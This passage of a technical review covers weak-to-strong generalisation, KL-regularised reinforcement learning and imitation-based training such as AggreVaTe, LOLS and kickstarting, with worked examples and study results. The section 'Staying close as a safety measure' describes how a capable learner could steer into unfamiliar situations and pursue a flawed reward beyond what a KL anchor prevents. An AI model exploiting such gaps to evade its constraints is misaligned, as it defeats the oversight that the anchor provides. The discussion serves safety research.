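In this model, the student's success depends on how long it trains. Signals such as faces and tails recur across many images, but each image also has its own noise. With plenty of data, the student learns the signals first, and its error on new images falls almost to zero. It still disagrees with many of the supervisor's wrong labels at this point, and it can fit them only by memorising the noise in individual images. When Oh and colleagues continued training until the student matched every label, its error on new images rose back to nearly that of the weak model.

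With little data, the student memorises noise from the start. If the amount of data is above a certain threshold, the student still learns the signals well enough to be nearly always right on new images, but below it, the student does worse.

Oliveira and Paquette calculate how much early stopping can achieve in a simpler kind of network, in which only the last layer trains. The teacher and the student differ only in width, meaning the number of artificial neurons. The teacher is as accurate as its width allows, and the student is infinitely wide. We can think of the teacher's output as a sum of patterns, which the student learns at different speeds. By time t, it has learned a share

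1 − e^(−ψt)

of each pattern, where ψ is larger for patterns that it learns faster. With ψ = 1 for a correct pattern and ψ = 0.01 for an erroneous one, the student has learned 99% of the first and 5% of the second at t = 5. By t = 500, it has learned all of the first and 99% of the second.

With unlimited training, the student reproduces the teacher, including its errors. If training stops at the best moment, the student's error can fall to roughly the square of the teacher's, but no lower. On a scale where always predicting zero has an error of 1, a teacher with an error of 0.1 could produce a student with an error of about 0.01.

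The student can attain the square when it learns all the patterns in the target at the same speed. If it learns some faster than others, there may be no single stopping time that suits them all, and the improvement can be smaller. The result also rests on an unproved assumption about random networks, though simulations agree closely with it.

Early stopping helps only if the errors are slower to learn than the truth. A blind spot can be a simple rule, such as always judging an animal by its background, and a student might learn that rule first. The right stopping time in the theorem also depends on the target and on the teacher's error, which developers can't determine from the teacher's labels, so they would need some correct labels to know when to stop.

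### Too few labels to copy every error

A student can beat its teacher even if it is no more capable than the teacher and fits every label the teacher gives it. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026) proves this for linear regression, in which a model predicts a number from a weighted sum of its inputs. The teacher and the student use the same inputs and the same training rule. The student beats the teacher only if the number of teacher-labelled examples is in an intermediate range.

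A model with two weights shows why. The true weights are 1 and 0, but the teacher has learned 1 and 0.5. The student receives a single example with inputs 1 and 0.1, which the teacher labels 1 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 1.05. Many pairs of weights fit this label, and training produces the pair with the smallest sum of squares, which is 1.04 and 0.10. The error in the second weight falls from 0.5 to 0.10, while the error in the first rises from 0 to 0.04. If the teacher also labels an example with inputs 1 and −0.1, only the teacher's weights fit both labels, so the student inherits the full error.

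A student trained on too few examples misses too much of what the teacher got right, while one trained on too many also picks up the teacher's noise. Depending on the noise and on how unevenly the inputs vary, the student can beat the teacher within one range of example counts, within two separate ranges, or at any count below the number of weights.

The example worked because the second input was small, so the label contained little information about the teacher's error. If the teacher's error had been in the first weight, the student would have copied most of it from the first example.

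Zeinalpour and Najafi also study a student with more features than its teacher. Under some conditions, the student beats the teacher only if the number of labels stays within limits. Under others, the student needs a minimum width, and more labels then help. They point to a large study of language-model distillation by Busbridge and colleagues (2025), in which more teacher-labelled examples eventually removed the student's advantage, even when the student was much larger than its teacher. This result is consistent with the upper limit on labels in Zeinalpour and Najafi's theory, but it doesn't show that the cause is the same.

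### Disagreement as a measure of the gain

If the student's improvement comes from not copying some errors, it should be related to how far the student and the teacher disagree after training. Several theories express this as

student's error ≤ teacher's error − misfit + ε,

where the misfit is the remaining distance between the two models' predictions, and ε is a correction term. The student is certain to beat the teacher if the misfit is larger than ε.

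Earlier versions of this result, beginning with work by Charikar and colleagues in 2024, have a geometric explanation. Each model's predictions can be drawn as a point on a plane, with its squared distance from the truth as the error. If the truth is at (2, 0) and the teacher is at (3, 2), the teacher's error is 1² + 2² = 5. The student can represent only points on the horizontal axis, so the closest it can get to the teacher is (3, 0). Its misfit, the squared distance to the teacher, is 4, and its error is the teacher's error minus that misfit (5 − 4 = 1). The student drops the vertical part of the teacher's error, which it can't represent, but copies the horizontal part in full.

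This argument requires that any mixture of two possible students is also a possible student, which usually isn't true of neural network classifiers. It also leaves ε largely unexplained. Xu and colleagues remove the mixture requirement by averaging over the different teachers and students that training could produce. They show that ε disappears when the student's predictions equal the average predictions of the teachers that could have led to it.

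Suppose the right answer is 10, and three equally likely teachers would answer 11, 12 and 13. Their average squared error is (1 + 4 + 9)/3, or about 4.67. A student that answers 12, whichever teacher it gets, has a squared error of 4. Its average misfit to the teachers is (1 + 0 + 1)/3, or about 0.67, which is exactly its advantage over their average. The student has removed the variation between the teachers but kept their average error of 2. Even though only one teacher supplies the labels, the gain again comes from averaging out errors that differ between teachers.

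A large disagreement between student and teacher is not in itself a good sign. A student that answers at random disagrees with its teacher a great deal, but its ε is also large. Training reduces the disagreement because the student learns only from the teacher's labels, so the student benefits only if the disagreement that remains is mostly about the teacher's errors. You can't tell whether it is from either model's predictions.

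In practice, students do seem to gain more on tasks where they differ more from their supervisors. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found this pattern when they trained strong students on weak supervisors' labels, using 12 pairs of language models and 15 datasets, and adjusted for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. They suggest that the student combines its own knowledge with complementary knowledge from the supervisor. A student that resembles its supervisor has less to add. They also found that more capable models tend to make more similar mistakes.

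### Misleading cues in the labels

A supervisor may rely on a cue that usually accompanies the right answer but doesn't determine it. Cows often appear in pastures and camels in deserts, so a classifier that judges by the background will be right about most photographs and wrong about a cow on sand. It will consistently make the same mistake on similar photographs.

Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, analyse this case in a linear model. Examples that break the usual pattern, such as cows on sand, form a minority whose share may differ between the data that trained the teacher and the data that the teacher labels for the student. If the shares are equal, the student always beats its teacher once it has enough labels. If they differ, the gain tends to shrink with the square of the difference, and the student can do worse than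 its teacher even with unlimited labels. For example, if 10% of the teacher's training photographs are atypical, the squared difference is 0.01 when 20% of the photographs it labels are atypical and 0.16 when 50% are.

The student's representation in this model separates the animal from the background better than the teacher's does, so the failure shows that greater capability is not enough when the labels are systematically wrong for one group. Experiments with image classifiers supported the theory.

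Liu and colleagues propose a second round of training in which the student learns only from the examples it was most confident about after the first round, with a loss that reduces the influence of labels that don't fit. The method requires no information about which examples belong to the minority, and it improved results across ten teacher–student pairs when the shares were far apart. But the student's confidence is not an independent check. If the student has become confident in the supervisor's error, the second round will keep the examples it learned that error from.

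## Optimising a reward while staying close to the reference

The students in the last section learned only from their teacher's labels, so their training gave no signal about which of their disagreements with the teacher were improvements. A reward can provide that signal, for instance by assigning 1 to a verified answer and 0 to any other. A penalty then keeps the learner close to the frozen reference. In language models, the reference is usually a copy of the learner from before this stage of training, called the base model here.

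### The objective and its solution

For a single situation, let ρ(a) be the reference's probability of action a, π(a) the learner's probability, and r(a) the reward. The learner maximises

Σ π(a) · r(a) − β · KL(π‖ρ).

The penalty is the reverse KL divergence, and β sets its weight. To find the best policy, we can define

π*(a) = ρ(a) · exp( r(a) / β ) / Z,

where Z is the sum of ρ(a) · exp(r(a)/β) over all actions, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives r(a) = β ln( π*(a) / ρ(a) ) + β ln Z. If we put this in place of the reward, ρ cancels out and the objective becomes

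β ln Z − β · KL(π‖π*).

The learner can't change β ln Z, and the KL divergence is zero only when π equals π*. The best policy is therefore π*, the reference's probabilities multiplied by exp(reward/β) and rescaled.

So this training amounts to on-policy distillation from a corrected teacher. The learner still minimises a reverse KL divergence, but to the reference policy reweighted by the reward.

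The table applies the formula to the four-action example.

| β | usual | faulty | rare | absent | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| reference alone | 0.600 | 0.390 | 0.010 | 0 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 0.703 | 0.277 | 0.019 | 0 | 0.37 |
| 0.25 | 0.826 | 0.073 | 0.102 | 0 | 0.51 |
| 0.1 | 0.288 | 0.001 | 0.711 | 0 | 0.85 |
| 0.05 | 0.003 | 0.000 | 0.997 | 0 | 1.00 |

As β falls, the error of commission fades quickly because it earns a low reward. The rare action recovers more slowly. It earns 0.5 more than the usual action but starts 60 times less likely, so it overtakes the usual action only when β is below 0.5/ln 60, or about 0.12. At β = 0.25, the learner still earns less than the 0.625 it would get by choosing at random. The absent action's probability stays at zero for every β, because the reward only rescales the reference probability, which is zero.

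### When a probability is almost zero

Language models rarely give a probability of exactly zero, so suppose the reference gives "absent" a probability of one in a million. Its probability can then grow under the formula, but "absent" and "rare" have the same reward, so "absent" stays 10,000 times less likely than "rare".

The formula also predicts where training ends only if the learner knows every action's reward. In practice, the learner can learn an action's reward only by trying it, so what it samples limits what it can learn. If it tries eight answers on each of a thousand visits, the chance that it ever tries "absent" is about 0.8%.

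In *The Invisible Leash*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) measure which problems a model solves at least once in a fixed number of attempts. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability s, at least one of n attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ. A success rate of one in 10,000 gives about a 10% chance of at least one success in 1,024 attempts and 56% in 8,192, so a model that never solves a problem in a small test may still solve it with more attempts.

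### Wrong answers that the check accepts

Dividing the solution for one action by the solution for another gives

π*(a) / π*(b) = ρ(a) / ρ(b) · exp( ( r(a) − r(b) ) / β ).

If two answers earn the same reward, the exponential is 1, so their relative odds are the same as under the reference. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) describes this kind of training as a filter that favours the answers the check accepts but leaves their relative proportions unchanged.

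Suppose a base model gives the right answer 20% of the time and a particular wrong answer 5% of the time, and a faulty check accepts both. With β = 0.1, the right answer rises to 80% and the wrong one to 20%. The learner now makes this error four times as often as the base model, although the error's share of the accepted answers is still one in five. The reference's blind spot survives because the check doesn't reject the wrong answer either.

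This result treats each problem separately, but a neural network uses the same parameters for all of them. Li and colleagues tested the effect of this sharing with a small transformer that learned 64 single-digit multiplications. Each multiplication had only 100 possible answers, so they could compute every probability exactly. The check accepted the right answer and one wrong answer per problem. In some runs each problem had a different accepted wrong answer, and in others all 64 had the same one. The check had the same number of errors in both cases.

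Before reinforcement learning, wrong answers made up 12.8% of the accepted ones. The table shows how many percentage points this share changed by.

| Training | A different wrong answer for each problem | The same wrong answer for all |
|---|---|---|
| standard optimiser | −10.4 | +2.8 |
| same, with three times the learning rate | −9.8 | +60.0 |
| sampled answers, in groups of eight | −10.3 | +66.3 |

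When the model raises the probability of an answer on one problem, it tends to raise it on others too. Accepting a wrong answer on one problem therefore makes that answer more likely on the others, and rejecting it makes it less likely. If the answer is accepted on only one problem, rejections on the other 63 can suppress it, but if it is accepted on all of them, nothing counteracts the increase. Giving each problem its own copy of the network removed this dependence, which is strong evidence that the shared parameters caused it.

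The +2.8 is an average over ten runs whose final shares ranged from 2% to 56%, with a median slightly below the starting point. Larger learning rates also reversed the suppression of isolated errors.

A stronger anchor brings the learner back towards the filter result, which can help or harm it. When each problem had a different wrong answer, strengthening the anchor by raising β to 0.3 stopped training from reducing the share of wrong answers, and lowered true accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%.

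Fixing some of the check's errors also helps more than fixing others. Li and colleagues compared two repairs that removed the same number of wrongly accepted answers. One targeted an error common to all problems, and the other targeted scattered errors. Repairing the common error left the model 8 points more accurate, or 38 points at the higher learning rate. The network had only about 100,000 parameters and the researchers had planted the errors, so the effects may not be the same size in language models.

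### Does reinforcement learning go beyond the base model?

If training mainly reweights what a model already does, a base model with enough attempts should solve whatever the trained model can. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The measure was pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Most of the trained models had learned through GRPO, which samples several answers to a problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

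The trained models did better on a single attempt, but the base models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. In a separate training run, single-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell.

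A base model could solve mathematics problems by guessing, so the researchers read its solutions to the hardest ones. Of 25 school problems that it solved in fewer than 5% of attempts, 24 had at least one solution with valid reasoning. The pattern was the same in programming, where guessing is much less plausible because an answer has to pass a set of tests. The base model also assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions, which is consistent with training having selected among solutions the base model already tended to write.

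Distillation gave a different result. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on the longer solutions of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, beat its base model at every number of attempts. A teacher can supply solutions that the learner would almost never have sampled.

The KL penalty can't fully explain the limit, because Yue and colleagues left it out when they compared six training algorithms. Adding a small penalty (β = 0.001) hardly changed single-attempt accuracy but made pass@128 much lower. Even without a penalty, the learner starts from the reference, which determines the answers it samples at first. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) also argue in *The Path Not Taken* that each update moves the learner only a short KL distance from its current policy, even when β is zero. Many such updates can still add up to a large change.

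### Resetting the reference

*ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) provides the main opposing evidence. It reported that a model trained for much longer could solve some kinds of problem that the base model failed to solve however many attempts it made, and that gains tended to be largest where the base model was weakest. ProRL started from a distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters and combined GRPO with a KL penalty. According to Zhu and colleagues, a public version was trained for over 3,000 steps on mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction-following.

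During training, ProRL periodically replaces the reference with a copy of the current learner, so the reference is frozen only between resets. If each round reaches its optimum, the second round multiplies the probabilities by exp(r/β) again, so two rounds at β = 0.25 have the same result as one round at β = 0.125. In the four-action example, the probability of rare rises from 0.01 to 0.10 after one round, 0.47 after two and 0.87 after three. Each reset thus weakens the constraint to stay close to the original reference. But absent still has a probability of zero, and equally rewarded answers keep their original odds relative to each other.

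Wu and colleagues, four of whom also worked on ProRL, later tested ProRL's models with up to 16,384 attempts per problem. They compared the results problem by problem, because a model can lose some problems and gain others without changing its total. The table counts the problems each model solved at least once.

| Trained model | Base and trained model | Only the trained model | Only the base model | Neither |
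|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL 1.5B, version 1 | 2,400 | 36 | 163 | 805 |
| ProRL 1.5B, version 2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| Nemotron 7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Skywork 7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| Nemotron 14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi-4 14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |

All six trained models lost more problems than they gained. Some of the changes must be luck, since a model may solve a very hard problem in one set of attempts and miss it in the next. But luck alone would produce about as many gains as losses, and there were 48 gains and 175 losses.

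ProRL also made real gains, mostly outside mathematics. On three kinds of puzzle, one of them a graph-colouring task, it stayed ahead of the base model up to the largest number of attempts. On another graph-colouring task, it solved 96% of problems at the first attempt, compared with 12% for the base model, and both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. On a puzzle about counting legs, ProRL solved 28% with one attempt, compared with 4% for the base model, but with 1,024 attempts it solved 30% and the base model solved 40%.

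Longer training didn't always preserve gains. On two of the benchmarks, intermediate versions of a trained model solved more problems than the starting model, but the final version solved fewer. ProRL also assigned lower probability than its base model to other models' reasoning on the lost problems. For Claude Sonnet 4's text on AIME 2024 problems, ProRL's typical probability per token was 47%, compared with 59% for the base model.

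The same model and dataset can produce the loss under one training method and not another. Wu and colleagues trained one base model on the same mathematics data with supervised learning and with DAPO, a relative of GRPO without a KL penalty. Supervised learning kept or increased the number of solvable problems on all six benchmarks, while DAPO reduced it on four. On Minerva, DAPO scored higher with one attempt per problem (40.8% to 36.0%), but supervised learning scored higher with 256 attempts (66.9% to 55.2%).

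Reinforcement learning can go beyond the base model, but so far it has mostly made existing successes more reliable. That greatly helps someone who wants one good answer, because a base model's single success in a thousand attempts is useful only if they can recognise it. The solutions that the model no longer samples after reinforcement learning matter more for further training, which cannot reinforce them.

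### Forward KL as the penalty

One proposed remedy reverses the direction of the penalty, since forward KL, unlike reverse KL, doesn't rule out the absent action.

Deng, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Reasoning Capabilities in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning Exploration*, combine forward KL with a bonus for entropy, which rewards the learner for spreading its probability over many actions. They prove that the best policy then gives some probability to every action, including those outside the reference's support. With a weight of 0.1 on both terms, the solution to the four-action example is:

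| Penalty | usual | faulty | rare | absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| reverse KL, β = 0.1 | 0.288 | 0.001 | 0.711 | 0 |
| forward KL and entropy bonus | 0.149 | 0.049 | 0.406 | 0.396 |

The absent action now gets 40% of the probability, but the faulty action keeps nearly 5%, so forward KL reduces errors of omission in exchange for retaining errors of commission. The learner must still sample the absent action to observe its reward.

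The researchers' full method, RAPO, also makes the reference's probabilities more even where rewards are low, and it again resets the reference during training. They trained two Qwen2.5 models and measured the share of AIME problems solved at least once in 1,024 attempts.

| Model and test | Base model | GRPO with reverse KL | Forward KL | RAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, AIME 2024 | 64.6% | 65.6% | 66.1% | 63.0% |
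| 3B, AIME 2025 | 60.0% | 64.6% | 70.6% | 65.3% |
| 7B, AIME 2024 | 77.7% | 74.4% | 68.8% | 80.9% |
| 7B, AIME 2025 | 64.6% | 65.7% | 80.0% | 71.4% |

Each test has only 30 problems, and neither version scores consistently higher. Forward KL alone did best on AIME 2025 but made the larger model 9 points worse than its base on AIME 2024. Ordinary GRPO beat the base model in three of the four comparisons, contrary to the pattern Yue and colleagues found.

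Deng and colleagues stress the results on problems the base model never solved. With the 7-billion-parameter model, RAPO reached 47.9% on this subset of AIME 2025 and GRPO reached 16.6%. These results can show gains over the base model but not losses, because the base model scores zero on the subset by definition.

### Reshaping the anchor

Another remedy keeps reverse KL but changes the distribution that the learner must stay close to. Lee, Kang and Hwang (2026), in *SAGE*, multiply the reference's probabilities by a guide function q, which gives the solution

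π*(a) ∝ q(a) · ρ(a) · exp( r(a) / β ).

If q is 10 for the rare action and 1 for the others, the rare action's probability rises from 0.10 to 0.53 at β = 0.25. The absent action stays at zero, a limit that Lee and colleagues acknowledge. In real tasks, nobody knows in advance which rare actions are right, so the best version of SAGE increases q wherever the model is uncertain about the next token, where a solution could often take another direction.

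The table gives average results on three mathematics benchmarks for a model with 7 billion parameters.

| Training | One attempt | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| base model | 22.7% | 70.8% |
| GRPO with reverse KL | 26.6% | 71.4% |
| GRPO without KL | 25.8% | 70.1% |
| GRPO with forward KL | 26.5% | 72.7% |
| GRPO with SAGE | 28.4% | 72.9% |

SAGE did best on both measures, but the differences are small compared with the variation between the five repetitions. With a model that already reasoned at length, SAGE raised single-attempt accuracy from 42.9% to 45.2%, while pass@64 fell from 77.8% to 77.4%.

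Removing the penalty increased the reward during training but lowered the test scores. Lee and colleagues interpret this as overfitting to the reward, which the penalty had limited. By contrast, Yue and colleagues found that their KL penalty lowered pass@128, the share of problems solved at least once in 128 attempts. The two studies used different models, data and penalty strengths, so it isn't clear when the penalty helps.

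### A different anchor strength for each problem

Developers can also vary the strength of the anchor. Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, examine training that rewards the learner if at least one of k attempts succeeds. They prove that the best policy has the same form as before, but with a different β for each problem:

effective β = β / ( k · (1 − p)^(k−1) ),

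where p is the learner's success rate on that problem at the end of training. For easy problems, 1 − p is small, so the effective β is large and the learner stays close to the reference. For hard ones it is smaller. With β = 0.25, the final success rates would be:

| Base model's success rate | Ordinary reward | Reward for one success in four attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5.2% | 28% |
| 90% | 99.8% | 90.1% |

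Training thus puts more weight on problems the model rarely solves and less on those it usually solves. Developers can estimate the base model's success rates once, compute the effective β for each problem, and then use an ordinary method that needs only one new answer per problem instead of k.

Matrenok and colleagues trained two models on an older set of mathematics problems and tested them on AIME 2026. Training with k above 1 usually improved the models less than ordinary training on a single attempt, but did better when they had many attempts. Setting k above 1 changes how much a model improves on each problem, but the filter result still holds within a problem, so a wrong answer that the check accepts keeps the same odds relative to the right one.

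### Playing with people in Diplomacy

Sometimes the reward doesn't capture everything that makes the reference useful. In the seven-player board game Diplomacy, for example, players need allies to win. A program that learns only by playing against itself may settle on conventions that people don't share, and then cooperate badly with people even if it plays well against copies of itself.

*Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2022) deals with this by using a model of human play as the anchor. Its method, piKL, searches for good moves but penalises KL divergence from the human model. The solution has the form above, with a move's estimated value in place of its reward. In Diplomacy without negotiation, piKL predicted human moves as well as pure imitation did and played much better.

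*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extended the method. Two agents entered a 200-game tournament with 62 human participants, and both had a higher average score than every person who played more than two games. It was worth staying close to the human model even where it was not the strongest player, because success depended on how the other players behaved.

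### Staying close as a safety measure

An imitator of people also inherits their limits, which can be an advantage. If no human demonstrator could or would carry out some disastrous plan, a faithful imitator shouldn't either. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) formalise this argument in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*. Their imitator asks the demonstrator for help when it is uncertain, and they prove that if an event would be unlikely with the demonstrator in charge, its probability is bounded with the imitator in charge. The guarantee covers only what the demonstrator rarely does, so the imitator can still learn errors that the demonstrator often makes.

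For a learner that also pursues a reward, a KL penalty provides less of this protection than it seems to. Suppose a disastrous event has a probability of one in a million under the reference, and the learner's KL divergence from the reference over a whole run is at most 1. The event's probability under the learner can still be as high as 9.5%. A divergence of 0.001 per token adds up to 1 over a thousand tokens. To make the event certain, the learner needs a divergence of ln(1,000,000), or about 13.8.

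*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) identifies a further problem, which arises because the reference is in practice a model that has learned to predict the trusted person, rather than the person. In a situation unlike any in its data, a careful predictor can't rule out that the person would behave in some new way, so it gives simple new behaviours a small but not negligible probability. A capable learner could bring about such a situation and then pursue its reward in a way the person never would. The paper proves that, for an idealised predictor, the total penalty for this has a limit that depends on how simple the new situation and the reward are to describe, however long the behaviour continues.

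They concede that current systems are too weak to show this failure fully, but they fine-tuned a language model and found some evidence that the result could matter in practice. The argument assumes that the reward differs from what the designers want, because leaving the reference would be harmless if the reward were right.

An anchor can also be too strong in unfamiliar situations. Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2021) studied this in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, using simulated walking and hand-manipulation tasks. Their reference models had learned from demonstrations to predict an average action and a standard deviation around it. Common kinds of reference model became overconfident in situations the demonstrations didn't cover, predicting a very small standard deviation.

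If the learner and the reference have the same standard deviation σ and their average actions differ by d, the KL penalty is d²/(2σ²). For d = 0.5, the penalty is 0.5 when σ is 0.5, but 50 when σ is 0.05. An overconfident reference has a small σ where its actions are least reliable, so the penalty is largest there, which made training slow and unstable. Rudner and colleagues replaced the reference with a model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the data, and the learners then did much better.

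## Improving on the reference and withdrawing it

An anchor pulls the learner towards the reference's actions, including the wrong ones. A reference can also help without recommending any action. The learner tries an action, the reference finishes the attempt, and the final reward measures how good that action is when the reference takes over afterwards. Because the method needs a reward, it includes a check independent of the reference from the start.

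### Choosing actions by their value

Let V(s) be the average total reward if the reference acts from situation s to the end. Let Q(s, a) be the average if the learner first takes action a in s and the reference then takes over. The difference, Q(s, a) − V(s), is the advantage of action a.

In the four-action example, V is 0.31. The advantage is +0.19 for usual, −0.31 for faulty, and +0.69 for both rare and absent. The learner chooses which action to try here, so it can try absent even though the reference never plays it. A learner that picks an action with the highest value earns 1 and avoids both the error of commission and the errors of omission.

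In longer tasks, the performance difference lemma gives the total gain:

value(learner) − value(reference) = Σ E[ Q(sₜ, aₜ) − V(sₜ) ], summed over t = 1 to H.

The situations sₜ and actions aₜ come from the learner's own runs. The proof uses the same step-by-step handover as DAgger's bound, and each handover replaces V(sₜ) with Q(sₜ, aₜ).

V(s) is the average of Q(s, a) over the reference's actions, so the highest Q(s, a) is at least V(s). If the learner always takes the action with the highest Q, every term in the sum is zero or positive, and the learner does at least as well as the reference.

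The guarantee assumes the values are exact. If each estimate can be off by up to e, the chosen action may be worse than the best one by up to 2e, so the learner could lose up to 2eH over a run of H steps. With e = 0.01 and 100 steps, the loss could be as high as 2.

### AggreVaTe

Ross and Bagnell (2014), in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*, turned this idea into an algorithm called AggreVaTe, an extension of DAgger:

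1. Let the current learner act until a randomly chosen step. In the first round, the expert can do this instead.
2. Try an action there.
3. Let the expert finish the run, and record the cost from that step onwards.
4. Add the result to all the data so far, retrain the learner to choose actions with low expected cost, and repeat.

DAgger counts every disagreement with the expert equally. Ross and Bagnell point out that a car that drives off a cliff immediately may agree with the expert perfectly from then on, since an expert in a falling car would go straight. AggreVaTe records the cost of the fall. But each AggreVaTe run tests only one action at one step, whereas DAgger gets a label for every situation in a run.

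After enough rounds, the learner's cost exceeds the expert's by at most H times the average extra cost per step of the best policy the learner can represent. This extra cost can be large if the expert is much more skilled than the learner. Suppose the expert can drive safely along a narrow cliff road, but the learner can manage only a longer, safer one. The expert's values favour the cliff road because the expert would finish the drive safely, so the learner takes it and eventually falls.

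### A blind spot hidden in the values

The opposite problem arises when the reference is worse than the learner could be. Suppose a learner must choose between two doors. Door A gives a reward of 5. Door B leads to a room where the right action gives 10 and the wrong one gives 2, and the reference always takes the wrong action.

If the reference finishes the attempts, door A has a value of 5 and door B a value of 2, so one round of improvement chooses A. By the lemma, this is at least as good as anything the reference would have done, but it achieves only half of the available value. Repeating the measurement doesn't help, because door B does have a value of only 2 for a policy that makes the reference's mistake.

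If the learner reaches the room, it can easily discover the right action there because the reward is immediate. To use what it learns there at the first decision, the learner has to finish some attempts itself. If it chooses the right action in the room with probability p, door B is worth 2 + 8p to it, which exceeds 5 when p is above 0.375.

*Learning to Search Better than Your Teacher* (Chang, Krishnamurthy et al., 2015) proves that this can happen in general. If an imperfect reference finishes every attempt, training can settle on a policy that would be much better with a single decision changed. To avoid this, the paper's algorithm, LOLS, tries every available action at each step of an attempt and, for each one, randomly picks the reference or the current learner to finish the attempt.

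Mixing only partly solves the problem. If the learner finishes a share m of the attempts, door B appears to be worth 2 + 8mp. With m = 0.5, the learner has to be right in the room more than 75% of the time before B looks better than A. If m is below 0.375, B never looks better, even if the learner is always right in the room.

Chang and colleagues tested LOLS on dependency parsing, in which a program identifies the word that each word in a sentence depends on. They used one optimal reference, one that chose correctly when the right choice was obvious and arbitrarily otherwise, and one that always chose arbitrarily. The table shows the percentage of words that the learner attached correctly when it started the attempts itself.

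| Reference | Reference finishes | Either finishes | Learner finishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| optimal | 90.7 | 90.5 | 86.9 |
| right when obvious | 87.1 | 90.2 | 86.8 |
| arbitrary | 75.8 | 89.4 | 87.5 |

Letting either the learner or the reference finish attempts barely lowered the learner's score with the optimal reference and raised it by 13.6 points with the arbitrary one. When the reference also started the attempts, the learner did worse, scoring at most 68.7 with the arbitrary reference, because it had too little practice in situations that followed its own mistakes.

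LOLS guarantees that the learner either does about as well as the reference and has little to gain from changing any one decision, or does substantially better than the reference. But the search can be slow. Chang and colleagues construct a task in which any method that changes one decision at a time needs a number of updates that grows exponentially with the number of steps.

### Several references

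Suppose the first reference always chooses door A, which pays 5, but would err behind door B. A second reference would earn 10 behind door B, but it always chooses door C, which pays only 1. A learner that follows whichever reference would earn more from each situation would therefore take door A and earn 5.

*Policy Improvement via Imitation of Multiple Oracles* (Cheng, Kolobov and Agarwal, 2020) proves that following the best reference in each situation is never worse than following any single reference. It also proposes that the learner look one step ahead, valuing each situation by the reference that would do best from there and choosing the action that leads to the highest total. The room behind door B is then valued at 10, so the learner goes through door B and follows the second reference. If both references made the same mistake in the room, the room would still be valued at only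 2.

Looking ahead can also improve on a reference that is better than the others everywhere, while following the best reference only copies it. However, Cheng and colleagues give a task in which following does better, because looking ahead assumes the learner will stick with one reference after the next step.

The values are unknown in practice, so their algorithm, MAMBA, learns them from attempts that a randomly chosen reference finishes. A setting between 0 and 1 controls how much the learner relies on the learned values. At 0, it does one-step improvement, as in AggreVaTe, and at 1 it does ordinary reinforcement learning on its own complete runs. Higher settings let the learner improve more but make its estimates noisier.

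Cheng and colleagues tried this on four simulated control tasks, using half-trained networks as references. In the task of balancing a pole on a cart, a setting of 0 beat the reference quickly but stopped short of the best possible score. A setting of 0.9 did better, and 0.5 did worst. Adding references weaker than the first also helped, though less in the more complex tasks. With a fixed number of attempts, each extra reference leaves fewer attempts for estimating the values of the others.

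A later paper, *Blending Imitation and Reinforcement Learning for Robust Policy Improvement* (2023), adds the learner's own policy to the set of references and reports that the learner can then keep improving even if all the original references are poor. In the two-door example, a learner that had found the right action in the room would count as the best reference there, and door B would get its full value of 10.

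### Letting the teacher's influence fade

Developers can also use a reference early in training and then remove it, much as a tutor withdraws help from a pupil. Schmitt, Hudson and colleagues (2018), in *Kickstarting Deep Reinforcement Learning*, add an imitation term to the learner's ordinary objective:

loss = reinforcement learning loss + w · Σ ρ(a) · ln( 1 / π(a) )

Here ρ is the teacher's policy and π is the student's. The student generates all the situations itself. The sum equals the forward KL divergence plus a constant. The weight w changes during training and should end at zero, whereas the anchors in the previous section usually keep a fixed weight.

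For the four-action example, the table shows which policy would be best at different weights.

| w | usual | faulty | rare | absent | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.28 | 0.03 | 0 | 0.37 |
| 0.1 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.84 | 0 | 0.90 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.004 | 0.98 | 0 | 0.99 |

At w = 0, only the reward counts, so the absent action is as good as the rare one. This removes the pressure to imitate, but a student that has already learned to choose the usual and faulty actions may rarely try anything else, much as the people in the tissue experiments kept making the AI's mistake after the AI was gone.

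Schmitt and colleagues trained agents on 30 tasks in three-dimensional environments, such as mazes and foraging. To tune w automatically, they trained several agents in parallel, and weaker agents periodically copied the network and settings of stronger ones, with small random changes. In the best agent, w had become negligible after 2 billion steps. A large student with a small teacher went on to score 56.9, compared with the teacher's 39.7, on a scale where 100 is human level.

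The student's larger network probably accounts for much of that lead. A large agent without a teacher also reached a score of 50, but needed about 1.5 times as many steps as the student. The teacher helped more early in training, cutting the steps needed to reach a score of 30 by a factor of nearly seven. With a specialist teacher for each task, the student needed about a tenth of the steps to match an agent trained from scratch, and it finished 42% higher.

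### A shrinking opening

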